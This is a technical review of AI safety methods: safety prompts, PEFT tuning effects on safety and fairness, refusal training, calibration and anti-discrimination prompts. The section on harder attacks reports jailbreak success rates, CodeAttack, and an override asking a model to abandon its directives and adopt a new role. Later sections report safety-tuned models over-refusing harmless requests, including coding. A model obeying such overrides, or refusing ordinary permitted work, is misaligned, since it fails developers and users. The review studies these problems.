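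A more serious problem is that half of the 16 MMLU scores for models with a safety prompt are below the roughly 25% that guessing gives. Llama-2-7B scored 23.7% even without a safety prompt, though Zhang, Ding and colleagues measured 48.3% for the same chat model. They also found that intention analysis lowered this score by only about one point.

Five of the 12 scores for the prompted 7B and 8B models are exactly 22.0%. A model that always gave the same letter would score this each time if that letter were right for 22% of the questions. Llama-3.1-70B with SAGE scored 23.3% on MMLU but 9.7 out of 10 for its open-ended answers, up from 9.0 without a prompt. A model that had lost nearly all its knowledge couldn't also write better answers, so the added text more likely changed the form of the reply, and the scoring program no longer found a valid answer where it expected one.

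Format doesn't account for the whole loss. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on MMLU without a prompt, 71% with SAGE and 61% with the Goal prompt. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 93% to 88% with the Goal prompt but did not change with SAGE. They designed SAGE, so they had a reason to present it well, but their figures suggest that a long prompt built around refusal can make a model worse at ordinary work.

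The same doubt applies to the bias test. BBQ consists of questions about people from different social groups, each with three possible answers, one of which is usually that the text does not say. Si and colleagues report only accuracy, which falls when a model picks a stereotype, picks the wrong person for another reason, or gives no usable answer. The ten-point drop on Mistral-7B may therefore reflect formatting errors as well as bias. It is also weak evidence about decisions such as loan approvals, where a prompt can name the attribute that the model should ignore.

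### Newer models and harder attacks

The newest models in Si and colleagues' study came out in July 2024. Other researchers have since tested safety prompts on different models and against attacks that hide the request better. Ding and colleagues also used phrase matching to measure how often seven kinds of jailbreak succeeded against three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Prompt | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
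|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 67% | 57% |
| Reminder | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| Examples of refusals | 66% | 50% | 11% |
| Intention analysis | 49% | 41% | 23% |
| Goal | 16% | 5% | 22% |
| SAGE | 5% | 1% | 1% |

Every prompt helped on every model, but with the older ones, far more attacks succeeded than their designers' tests had suggested. The averages also hide large differences between attacks. One method, CodeAttack, presents the harmful request as computer code to complete. It still succeeded more than 90% of the time against all three models with a reminder in place, compared with between 0% and 26% with the Goal prompt.

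*Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, found a similar weakness in intention analysis on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method did well on average but poorly against complex jailbreaks. In one failure, the user told the model to disregard its earlier directives and take on a new role, and the model did so before completing the safety analysis. A safety prompt and a jailbreak reach the model as parts of the same input, so a later instruction can compete with the developer's.

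*ReasoningGuard* (2025) is one of the few papers to compare prompting and fine-tuning directly on the same models. It tested a reminder on two smaller reasoning models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Averaged over plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, the reminder was less effective on both models than two defences that use fine-tuning, RealSafe-R1 and SafeKey. Reasoning models might have been expected to make better use of a reminder, because they write out a chain of thought before they answer.

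A prompt can do more when it names the specific mistake the model makes. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests that look harmless until the model combines facts scattered through a long text. A system prompt told the model to consider whether the combined information could do harm. On one task with 64,000 tokens of text, the share of safe responses from GPT-4.1 rose from 13% to 67%. This is a large improvement for a few sentences of prompting, but the model still responded unsafely a third of the time. The prompt also helped the other two models tested, though its effect on over-refusal varied by model.

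### The running cost of a long prompt

Fine-tuning costs money once, while a prompt adds to the cost of every query. If a company could fine-tune on *D* tokens, at 6 FLOP per parameter and token, or instead add Δ tokens to every query, at 2, the prompt will have used as much compute as the fine-tuning after *N* queries:

$$N=\frac{6PD}{2P\,\Delta}=\frac{3D}{\Delta}$$

The number of parameters *P* cancels, so the break-even point does not depend on model size. Si and colleagues measured the length of each query on Llama-2-7B. The last column below compares the added input with fine-tuning on 64 million tokens, the earlier example of training cost.

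| Prompt | Input tokens | Answer tokens | Seconds per query | Queries to break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 324 | 8.6 | – |
| System prompt | 216 | 300 | 8.5 | 1.5 million |
| SAGE | 273 | 336 | 9.6 | 1.0 million |
| Intention analysis | 553 | 258 | 7.9 | 410,000 |
| Goal | 896 | 240 | 8.2 | 240,000 |

The Goal prompt adds 810 tokens to each query, so after about 240,000 queries it has used more compute than the fine-tuning. A service that handles 10,000 queries a day would reach that number in less than a month. LoRA needs less compute than the fine-tuning, so the prompt exceeds it sooner, after about 160,000 queries.

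With the Goal prompt, Llama-2-7B's answers were 83 tokens shorter, and allowing for this raises the break-even point to about 260,000 queries. Caching has a larger effect. The instruction and examples are identical in every query, so if they come before the user's message, the provider can process them once and store the result. If that removed 90% of the computation for the added text, the break-even point would be 2.4 million queries.

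FLOP counts also overstate the delay for users. A model processes its input in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time, so shorter answers can offset the time added by a longer prompt. The Goal prompt made Llama-2-7B about 5% faster per query and the 70B model about 8% slower.

The sums are small. Fine-tuning a 7B model costs about $6 in GPU time, and adding the Goal prompt to 240,000 queries costs about the same. For a customer who pays per token through an API, the added text would cost more, about $190 for the same number of queries at an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens. That is still less than a day's pay for an engineer in many countries, and fine-tuning also requires someone to collect the data and test the result.

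Zhang, Yang and colleagues also trained the Goal instruction into Llama-2-13B by fine-tuning it on 10,000 harmless queries and 500 harmful instructions disguised with jailbreaks. The trained model needs only a short instruction instead of the long prompt with its examples. Jailbreaks succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. When the training data contained no jailbreaks, the rate was 34%. Each harmful instruction appears with two different responses, so the dataset has about 11,000 examples. If they average 500 tokens, one pass through them takes as much compute as processing the long prompt for about 20,000 queries.

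Compute is therefore a reason for a busy service to prefer fine-tuning if it has the model's weights and good training data. Many organisations have neither, but they can still prompt a model through an API. Customers who lose access to OpenAI's fine-tuning platform will have no cheaper way than prompting to run the same instruction.

Prompts are also quick to change, so developers often try them first after a public failure. If a new prompt makes the model refuse too much, the developer can restore the old one within minutes, whereas undoing a bad fine-tuning run requires going back to earlier weights and possibly repeating the tests. A company can try two prompts on different groups of users and record when each was in use. It can also give a hospital and a games company different rules without maintaining two models.

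A company that plans to fine-tune later can use the prompt to reduce the harm while it collects training data. Si and colleagues suggest saving the refusals and explanations that a prompted model writes and turning them into training examples. Someone has to remove the needless refusals first, or the fine-tuned model will learn those too.

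## What does parameter-efficient tuning do to safety and fairness?

An organisation with a model's weights and some training data can tune the model instead of relying on a prompt. It will usually choose a PEFT method because full fine-tuning needs far more memory. Most organisations tune a model for a task, such as answering customers or summarising medical notes, and any change in how the model responds to harmful requests is a side effect. A safety team can also use the same methods to teach a model to refuse such requests.

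*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) warns that LoRA can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, whereas *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, by Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), recommends LoRA for adding them. Both can be right, because the warning is about training on ordinary tasks and the recommendation is about training on refusals.

### How the four methods work

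With LoRA, the model uses *W′* in place of a frozen weight matrix *W*:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the two trained matrices are *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*). The developer chooses the rank *r*, which is a small number, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but rank 8 means training only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, but it can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions.

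IA3 trains vectors that rescale numbers the model already computes:

$$k' = l_k \odot k,\qquad v' = l_v \odot v,\qquad h' = l_h \odot h$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The keys *k* determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, the values *v* determine what it takes from them, and *h* is an intermediate result in the feed-forward part of each layer. Every entry of the three trained vectors starts at 1, so the model is unchanged when training begins. IA3 needs only 4,096 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows. Unlike LoRA's update, the change IA3 makes to that matrix need not have low rank, because it can rescale every row by a different amount.

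In prompt-tuning, the *m* trained vectors go in front of the embeddings *e*(*x*), which represent the user's text:

$$[\,p_1,\dots,p_m,\;e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n)\,]$$

Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers add 81,920 parameters to the model in total. P-tuning also puts vectors in front of the text, but it trains a small network to produce them, $p_i = g_\phi(z_i)$. After training, the developer can store the vectors and discard the network.

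LoRA is by far the most common PEFT method. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) collected the settings of almost 50,000 PEFT models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and found that 96% used LoRA.

### Safety after harmless tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards, and reported that some PEFT methods might do even more damage. Taraghi and colleagues tested this across methods on four models already trained to follow instructions: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B. They tuned each on about 20,800 examples from one of two cleaned conversation datasets, varying the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the training objective. The objective was either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs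 of better and worse answers.

Three repeats of each combination gave 264 models. The researchers dropped ten that produced invalid outputs and 19 that could barely hold a conversation, which left 235. If the dropped models were the least safe, the results understate the worst cases.

The safety test has 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of eleven categories, and another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Before tuning, Llama gave safe replies to 94% of the requests, Gemma to 92%, Qwen to 84% and Mistral, which had no specific safety training, to 55%.

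On average, tuning lowered safety by 2.6 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant, but this average combines gains and losses. The table gives standardised effect sizes for the change from the original models, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A dash means no significant change.

| Group of tuned models | Safety | Fairness test, ambiguous questions | Fairness test, clear questions |
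|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | better, 0.40 (p = 0.059) | worse, 0.62 | – |
| IA3 | better, 0.64 | – | – |
| Prompt-tuning | worse, 0.73 | worse, 0.63 | worse, 0.82 |
| P-tuning | worse, 0.72 | worse, 0.86 | worse, 0.58 |
| Llama | – | worse, 0.49 | worse, 0.48 |
| Mistral | – | worse, 0.81 | worse, 0.46 |
| Qwen | – | – | – |
| Gemma | worse, 1.04 | worse, 0.54 | worse, 0.59 |

LoRA's safety gain narrowly missed significance, but LoRA did significantly better than P-tuning (0.79). IA3 did better than prompt-tuning (0.94) and P-tuning (0.96). IA3 was also the most predictable method, with a standard deviation of 3 points in its safety changes, compared with 11 for P-tuning.

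Mistral showed no significant change, but this is not reassuring because its results varied the most, with a standard deviation of 15 points. LoRA and IA3 often made it safer, while P-tuning caused some of the largest drops in safety in the study. The method and the model mattered much more than the dataset, learning rate or number of training passes.

P-tuning made models less safe in all eleven categories and prompt-tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each made them safer in six. Averaged over all the tuned models, safety fell most in fraud, adult content and child abuse content. The original models had handled the last two almost perfectly, so a company that checks only the categories where its model was weak could miss the decline.

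Taraghi and colleagues then tuned 96 more models on programming exercises. Safety again fell relative to the original models, this time significantly, but did not differ significantly from the matching conversational runs. As a further check, they had GPT-4.1 judge 19,800 replies that Llama Guard 2 had already judged. GPT-4.1 was somewhat stricter with LoRA and IA3 but ranked the methods in the same order.

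### Fairness changed separately from safety

The fairness test was a cleaned version of BBQ-Lite with 15,876 questions about nine kinds of social group. Each question has an ambiguous version and a clear one. In one example, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The clear version adds that the boy is afraid of failing.

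Most of the damage was on ambiguous questions. In the worst-affected quarter of cases, accuracy fell by at least 13 points, which means that the models named a person when they should have said the text did not say. The largest falls were on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. The researchers also computed a bias score from the answers that did name someone:

$$\text{bias} = 2\times\frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1$$

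On clear questions, this score rose slightly across all the tuned models (0.26), but no single method changed it significantly. Tuning therefore made the models draw unsupported conclusions more often, but there is no strong evidence that it made those conclusions more stereotyped.

If anything, LoRA improved safety, but it lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions. Llama's safety barely changed, but its accuracy fell on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. A company therefore can't infer a model's fairness from its safety, or the reverse, and safety tests are much more common than fairness tests. DPO harmed fairness less than supervised fine-tuning did, with a large difference on ambiguous questions (0.81).

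### Why LoRA and IA3 came out safer

Taraghi and colleagues suggest that LoRA and IA3 leave the core of a model's safety training intact, while prompt-tuning and P-tuning change how the model represents its input and may bypass that training. They did not test this explanation.

The number of trained parameters can't explain the pattern. Prompt-tuning with 20 vectors trains about 82,000 parameters in total, and LoRA at rank 4, the setting in the main experiments, exceeds that after adapting three 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Low rank doesn't explain the pattern either, since IA3 did well without it. If low rank protected the safeguards, higher ranks should have given worse results. In one set of runs, safety improved by 4.9 points at rank 4, 6.1 at rank 8 and 7.1 at rank 16, although the differences between ranks were not significant.

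The training data may partly explain these results. Both conversation datasets contain filtered answers from other chat models, and some of those answers are probably refusals. A method that fits a model closely to such data could make a model like Mistral safer just by teaching it to imitate the refusals. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning may also have damaged the models more generally. Of the 19 models discarded for poor conversation, 13 were prompt-tuned versions of Llama.

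P-tuning's poor safety result also depended on its settings. In the same set of runs, safety fell by 15.3 points with 20 vectors but rose by 2.3 with 50 and by 2.6 with 100, both better than IA3's gain of about 1 point. Changing the number of vectors therefore reversed the result for P-tuning's average safety, although the paper concludes that such settings don't reverse its broad pattern. P-tuning's accuracy on ambiguous questions still fell by more than 20 points. Prompt-tuning's safety got worse with more vectors, falling by 13.2 points at 100. The strongest argument for LoRA and IA3 is therefore their reliability, since neither lowered average safety at any setting tested.

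### Specialist data and smaller models

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (corrected version, September 2026) covers models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Its author tuned TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on healthcare, legal and financial data. He used rank-16 LoRA on weights compressed to 4 bits and compared this baseline with three strategies for preserving safety. He tested each combination with clean and with deliberately misleading training data, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 216 runs.

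The table shows the baseline results with clean data. The TruthfulQA score is the share of probability a model gives to true answers. The last two columns show how many of 200 plainly harmful requests the model failed to refuse.

| Model and training data | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | Not refused before | Not refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | 53.1% | 46.2% | 1.5% | 11.8% |
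| Gemma-2 2B, legal | 53.1% | 52.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | 53.1% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | 43.4% | 40.8% | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, legal | 43.4% | 45.6% | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | 43.4% | 45.6% | 8.5% | 11.2% |

TinyLlama refused nothing before tuning, so tuning could not make it less safe. Misleading training data made no consistent difference. The study has no significance tests, and several of the changes amount to only a few requests out of 200, but healthcare data made both of the other models less truthful and less safe.

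None of the three strategies for preserving safety reduced the number of harmful requests that Gemma and Llama failed to refuse. The first, DPO on 5,000 preference pairs, had almost no effect. Its loss stayed near 0.693 (ln 2), the value for a model that doesn't distinguish the better answer from the worse.

The second strategy mixed general safety conversations into the specialist data. On average, it raised the share of requests that models failed to refuse by 10 percentage points, but the effect varied widely. Three runs of Gemma on financial data, identical except for the random seed, failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of requests. These runs also used much more legal and financial data than the baseline, so the extra data may have caused some of the increase.

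The third trained a separate safety adapter and added half its effect to the specialist one. This left refusals almost unchanged but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another 4 points. An earlier version of the study had merged the adapters incorrectly. Leaving out the scaling factors, with *d* for the specialist adapter, *s* for the safety adapter and λ = 0.5, the intended update is

$$B_dA_d+\lambda B_sA_s$$

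The first attempt added the matrices before multiplying them:

$$(B_d+\lambda B_s)(A_d+\lambda A_s)=B_dA_d+\lambda(B_dA_s+B_sA_d)+\lambda^2B_sA_s$$

The faulty merge applied the safety update at a quarter of its strength instead of half, added two products that neither training run produced, and left out part of the safety adapter. With this merge, the share of requests not refused rose by 9 points instead of 1.

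The safety data was probably a larger problem. Both the data mixing and the safety adapter used the preferred answers from a public dataset of human preferences, and most of those answers are helpful replies rather than refusals. Applying the safety adapter to Gemma alone, with no specialist training, raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%.

The earlier version also reported that legal data had destroyed Llama's safety, with the model failing to refuse 70% of harmful requests. The scoring program missed refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, while the model wrote a curly one. The corrected figure is 10%.

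### Using LoRA to teach refusal

Safety training can make a model worse at other work, which researchers call the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning as

$$\text{tax}=\max\big(0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\big)$$

where *J* is the average score on harmless reasoning problems, θ₀ the weights before safety training and θ the weights after it.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each on harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested it on 310 other harmful requests and on mathematics, science and programming. Full fine-tuning made the models safer and clearly worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the originals, though a few fell slightly, such as the 14B model's programming score.

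A rank of 1 was enough, which means training 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Adapting only the middle third of the 14B model's layers worked almost as well as adapting all of them. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses, so a very small update may be enough for refusal.

The test requests were plain, without jailbreaks. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained on 4,000 jailbreaks with safe responses and tested on other jailbreaks. They used ordinary chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the table, "mixed" means they added 12,000 general examples to protect the models' other abilities.

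| Model and training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
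| Full fine-tuning, mixed | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

LoRA blocked more jailbreaks than full fine-tuning on mixed data. It also needed no general examples, so developers don't have to find the right mixture by trial and error. It was less effective at preserving knowledge in Mistral-7B, whose knowledge score fell from 56.8% to 53.4%.

Llama's score of 9.3% after full fine-tuning is far below chance, so forgetting the material can't be the only cause. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman likewise mention that theirs often refused to write code. Part of the measured safety tax is therefore over-refusal, and LoRA does better partly because it causes less over-refusal. Neither paper's main results include a test designed for over-refusal, such as XSTest.

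A developer can also repeat the process as people find new jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on them in successive rounds. With LoRA, the jailbreaks' success rate against Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while the model's knowledge score dropped by less than a point. But the groups were fixed in advance, whereas real attackers would adapt to each round.

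### Does low rank protect a model or limit what it can learn?

Learning less is probably not the only reason LoRA preserves other abilities, since in the refusal results it reached nearly the same safety as full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also compared the models after every pass through the data, and stopping full fine-tuning early did not match LoRA's combination of safety and reasoning. But they used the same learning rate for both methods. Full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate than LoRA, so it might have done less damage with one.

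*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that harmless fine-tuning generally weakened safeguards less with LoRA than with full tuning, and attributes this to LoRA's small, localised updates. In language models, however, Mou and colleagues found that LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers. They argue that the direction of the change matters rather than its size. The main directions of LoRA's update had a similarity below 0.1 to those of the original weights, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning, so LoRA should interfere less with what the model already does.

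The low figure is not very remarkable, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016. An update unrelated to the original weights would also score near zero. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a smaller difference between the methods, and when they forced LoRA's update further from the original directions, the gains were modest and inconsistent. Low rank isn't enough to protect a model's general abilities either. Llama's declined more when Mou and colleagues trained LoRA on finance and programming data instead of refusals.

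In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory, protection and limited learning come from the same constraint. They consider a linear model that already performs an old task and learns a new one. The two tasks use separate directions in the input, but the new data has slight noise in the old task's directions. If full fine-tuning runs to the end, the model learns to ignore that noise, which erases the old task completely.

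LoRA has only *r* directions to spend. If the new task needs many more than that, LoRA can't learn it:

$$L_{\text{new}}\;\ge\;C\Big(1-\frac{r}{\dim_{\text{new}}}\Big)$$

If *r* is larger than the rank of the new task, *r*<sub>new</sub>, LoRA learns the task and uses the spare directions to erase parts of the old one:

$$L_{\text{old}}\;\lesssim\;C\,\frac{r-r_{\text{new}}}{\dim_{\text{old}}}$$

*C* is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and "dim" is the effective number of directions a task uses. With four spare directions, an old task that uses about 118 directions loses at most 3% of *C*, while one that uses 15.5 could lose 26%. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple, as refusal seems to be, and the ability being preserved is complex, as reasoning presumably is.

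The theory assumes that the two tasks use separate directions, which may not hold in a real model. The theory paper tested one prediction by teaching refusal to Qwen2-1.5B, a small chat model, and measuring its performance on simple reading tasks. LoRA no longer balanced safety and usefulness well, which the paper attributes to following instructions being less complex than reasoning. But LoRA worked well on the chat models of Mou and colleagues, which were about five times as large and faced harder tests. Model size or the choice of test could explain the difference, and neither paper measured how many directions these abilities use.

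The limit on what LoRA can learn is clearer with a different training objective. When Mou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 29% of the time after LoRA and 16% after full fine-tuning on the same safety data. LoRA kept the mathematics score at 71.6%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 66.4%. A developer whose LoRA model is still too easy to jailbreak can try a higher rank before paying for full fine-tuning. If safety doesn't improve, rank was probably not the limit, and the higher rank may only put other abilities at risk.

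## Can bias, shortcuts and overconfidence be corrected with a small change?

A very small update can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, perhaps because it can already recognise most of them. If so, a small update should also correct other faults where the model has the information it needs but uses it badly. Researchers have tried small corrections on classifiers that rely on shortcuts, on overconfident models, and on models that treat job applicants differently by race or gender.

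### Retraining only the last layer

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it, such as blue water in photographs of sea turtles. In Waterbirds, a standard test, a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 95% have the expected background. The two mismatched groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, contain only 240 images in total.

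The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer gives each feature a weight and adds them up. Suppose there are only two features, the background and the bird's appearance, and they make mistakes independently. If a feature points to the right class with probability *p*, its best weight is

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The background predicts the kind of bird correctly 95% of the time, so its weight is ln 19, or 2.94. If the bird's appearance predicts it correctly 94% of the time, its weight is 2.75. When the two disagree, the prediction follows the background because its weight is larger. This rule has the lowest average error on this data, but it misclassifies most of the birds that appear on a background unusual for their kind. In data where half of each kind of bird appears on each background, the background is right only 50% of the time,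 so its weight is ln 1, or zero, and the prediction depends only on the bird's appearance.

Real features are graded and far more numerous, but the same correction works if some of them describe the bird well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson checked this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) by testing Waterbirds classifiers on birds against plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% with the usual backgrounds to 93.7% with grey ones. For a classifier trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A model trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other models had learned to recognise birds almost as well.

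Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the last layer, froze the rest of the network and trained a new last layer on held-out data with the same number of examples from each group. In their image model, this means training about 4,000 of more than 20 million parameters. The table compares this method with Group DRO, which trains the whole network and gives extra weight to the group on which the network performs worst.

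| Task and shortcut | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, from the background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair, from the person's sex | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradictory sentences, from words like "no" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
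| Toxic comments, from the group mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new last layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four tasks. Average accuracy fell because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

Training a last layer on 1.2 million images takes minutes on one GPU once the network has computed the features. The labels are likely to cost more than the computation, because someone has to identify the shortcut and find enough examples where it gives the wrong answer. Methods that train the whole network usually need such labels too, at least for choosing their settings.

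This correction fails when the network hasn't learned the right features. In another test by Kirichenko and colleagues, each image had a handwritten digit above a car or a truck. A new last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks if the digit had predicted the vehicle in every training image, but it could if 1% of those images had broken the pattern.

A new last layer also did little to make a classifier judge objects by their shape instead of their texture. On images where the two conflict, it raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%. Training from scratch on images with altered textures raised that share to 81%. However, that model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60%, compared with 76% for the standard model.

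Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts. A hospital would therefore need to test the corrected classifier on more than the groups it balanced for retraining.

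A chatbot's last layer scores every possible next token, so it isn't devoted to one decision. The method is more useful for a company that turns a language model into a classifier, for example to screen comments.

### Teaching a model when to doubt its answers

In symbols, calibration means that, for every level of confidence *p*,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

Researchers usually measure the error by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps:

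$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in bin *m*, and ECE stands for expected calibration error. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, its ECE is 30%.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of about 50%.

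The smallest correction, temperature scaling, changes one number. It divides the model's internal score *z* for "this answer is correct" by a temperature *T* before converting it to a probability, σ(*z*/*T*). If *T* is above 1, every confidence moves towards 50%, which can reduce overconfidence. The answers are still ranked by confidence in the same order, so AUROC can't improve.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting with training as ways to get a model's confidence in an answer. One prompt asked whether a proposed answer was true, and the probability the model gave to "True" was used as its confidence. Another asked the model for its confidence as a percentage. Both were tested on MMLU questions with the answer choices removed, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

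The prompts generally gave poorly calibrated confidence, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. AUROC rose slightly with accuracy, but even the best prompted model scored far below the weakest model that Kapoor and colleagues had trained for the purpose. They point out that a model trained to imitate human writing may also imitate people's poor judgement of their own knowledge.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier evidence that, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities. Token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence in long answers because a model may have high confidence in a fact but divide the probability among many ways of phrasing it.

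Kapoor and colleagues trained on about 20,000 of the models' own answers, each marked right or wrong. They compared rank-8 LoRA, which could change the models' features, with a small network that took the frozen features as input. The small network beat the prompts on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open questions required LoRA. The frozen features therefore seem to contain some of the needed information, but less of it than the Waterbirds classifiers' features did.

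About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000, and gains slowed after about 5,000. Each training run took one to three GPU-days on older chips. An expert who spends three minutes on each answer would need 50 hours to grade 1,000, so the grading could easily cost more than the computing. When the right answers are known, another model can do the grading, as one did in this study.

Training also needed a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. Removing the penalty raised the average ECE from 10.8% to 29.9% but hardly changed AUROC.

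The trained estimates held up on unfamiliar subjects and question formats, and confidence was lower on questions that have no answer. To test whether the models had only learned which topics are hard, the researchers repeated the training with incorrect answers swapped in but kept the original right-or-wrong labels. These estimates were about as good as those from frozen features, so topic difficulty explains part of the result. Training on the real answers worked much better, which suggests that the models also learned to judge the answers.

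One model can estimate another's reliability. Mistral 7B was better at predicting LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes than LLaMA-2 7B was. A company with only API access to a closed model could therefore train a small open model to score the closed model's answers.

These methods add a warning but don't make the answers more accurate. In Kapoor and colleagues' setup, a separate set of weights produces the warning. In a preliminary study with 181 people, participants relied more on answers with high confidence scores when the scores were informative. The scores helped the weakest participants most and did less for average accuracy.

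These tests used versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, which are now old. Longer post-training could have made newer models better or worse at stating their confidence. A company needs graded answers to find out. If calibration is poor, it can train the model on most of those answers and keep the rest for a final test.

### Prompts and internal edits against discrimination

Safety prompts can lower accuracy on bias tests, but a prompt written specifically against discrimination may do better. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested such prompts on the company's own Claude 2.0. They wrote 9,450 questions about 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer. Within each kind, only the person's age, race and gender varied, and "yes" was always the good outcome for the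 person.

Their discrimination score compares the log-odds of "yes" for a group with those for a 60-year-old white man:

$$\text{score}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{baseline}}}{1-p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A score of 1 means that if the baseline probability is 50%, the other group's probability is 73%. Without a special prompt, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and was less favourable to older people.

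Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it must ignore demographic details included by mistake, reduced the average score to about 0.15, a difference of less than four percentage points from a baseline of 50%. A model that approved everybody would score zero, so the researchers also checked that the decisions still resembled the original ones, and found a correlation of about 92%. But the descriptions were only a paragraph long, and Tamkin and colleagues warned that documents such as résumés might give different results.

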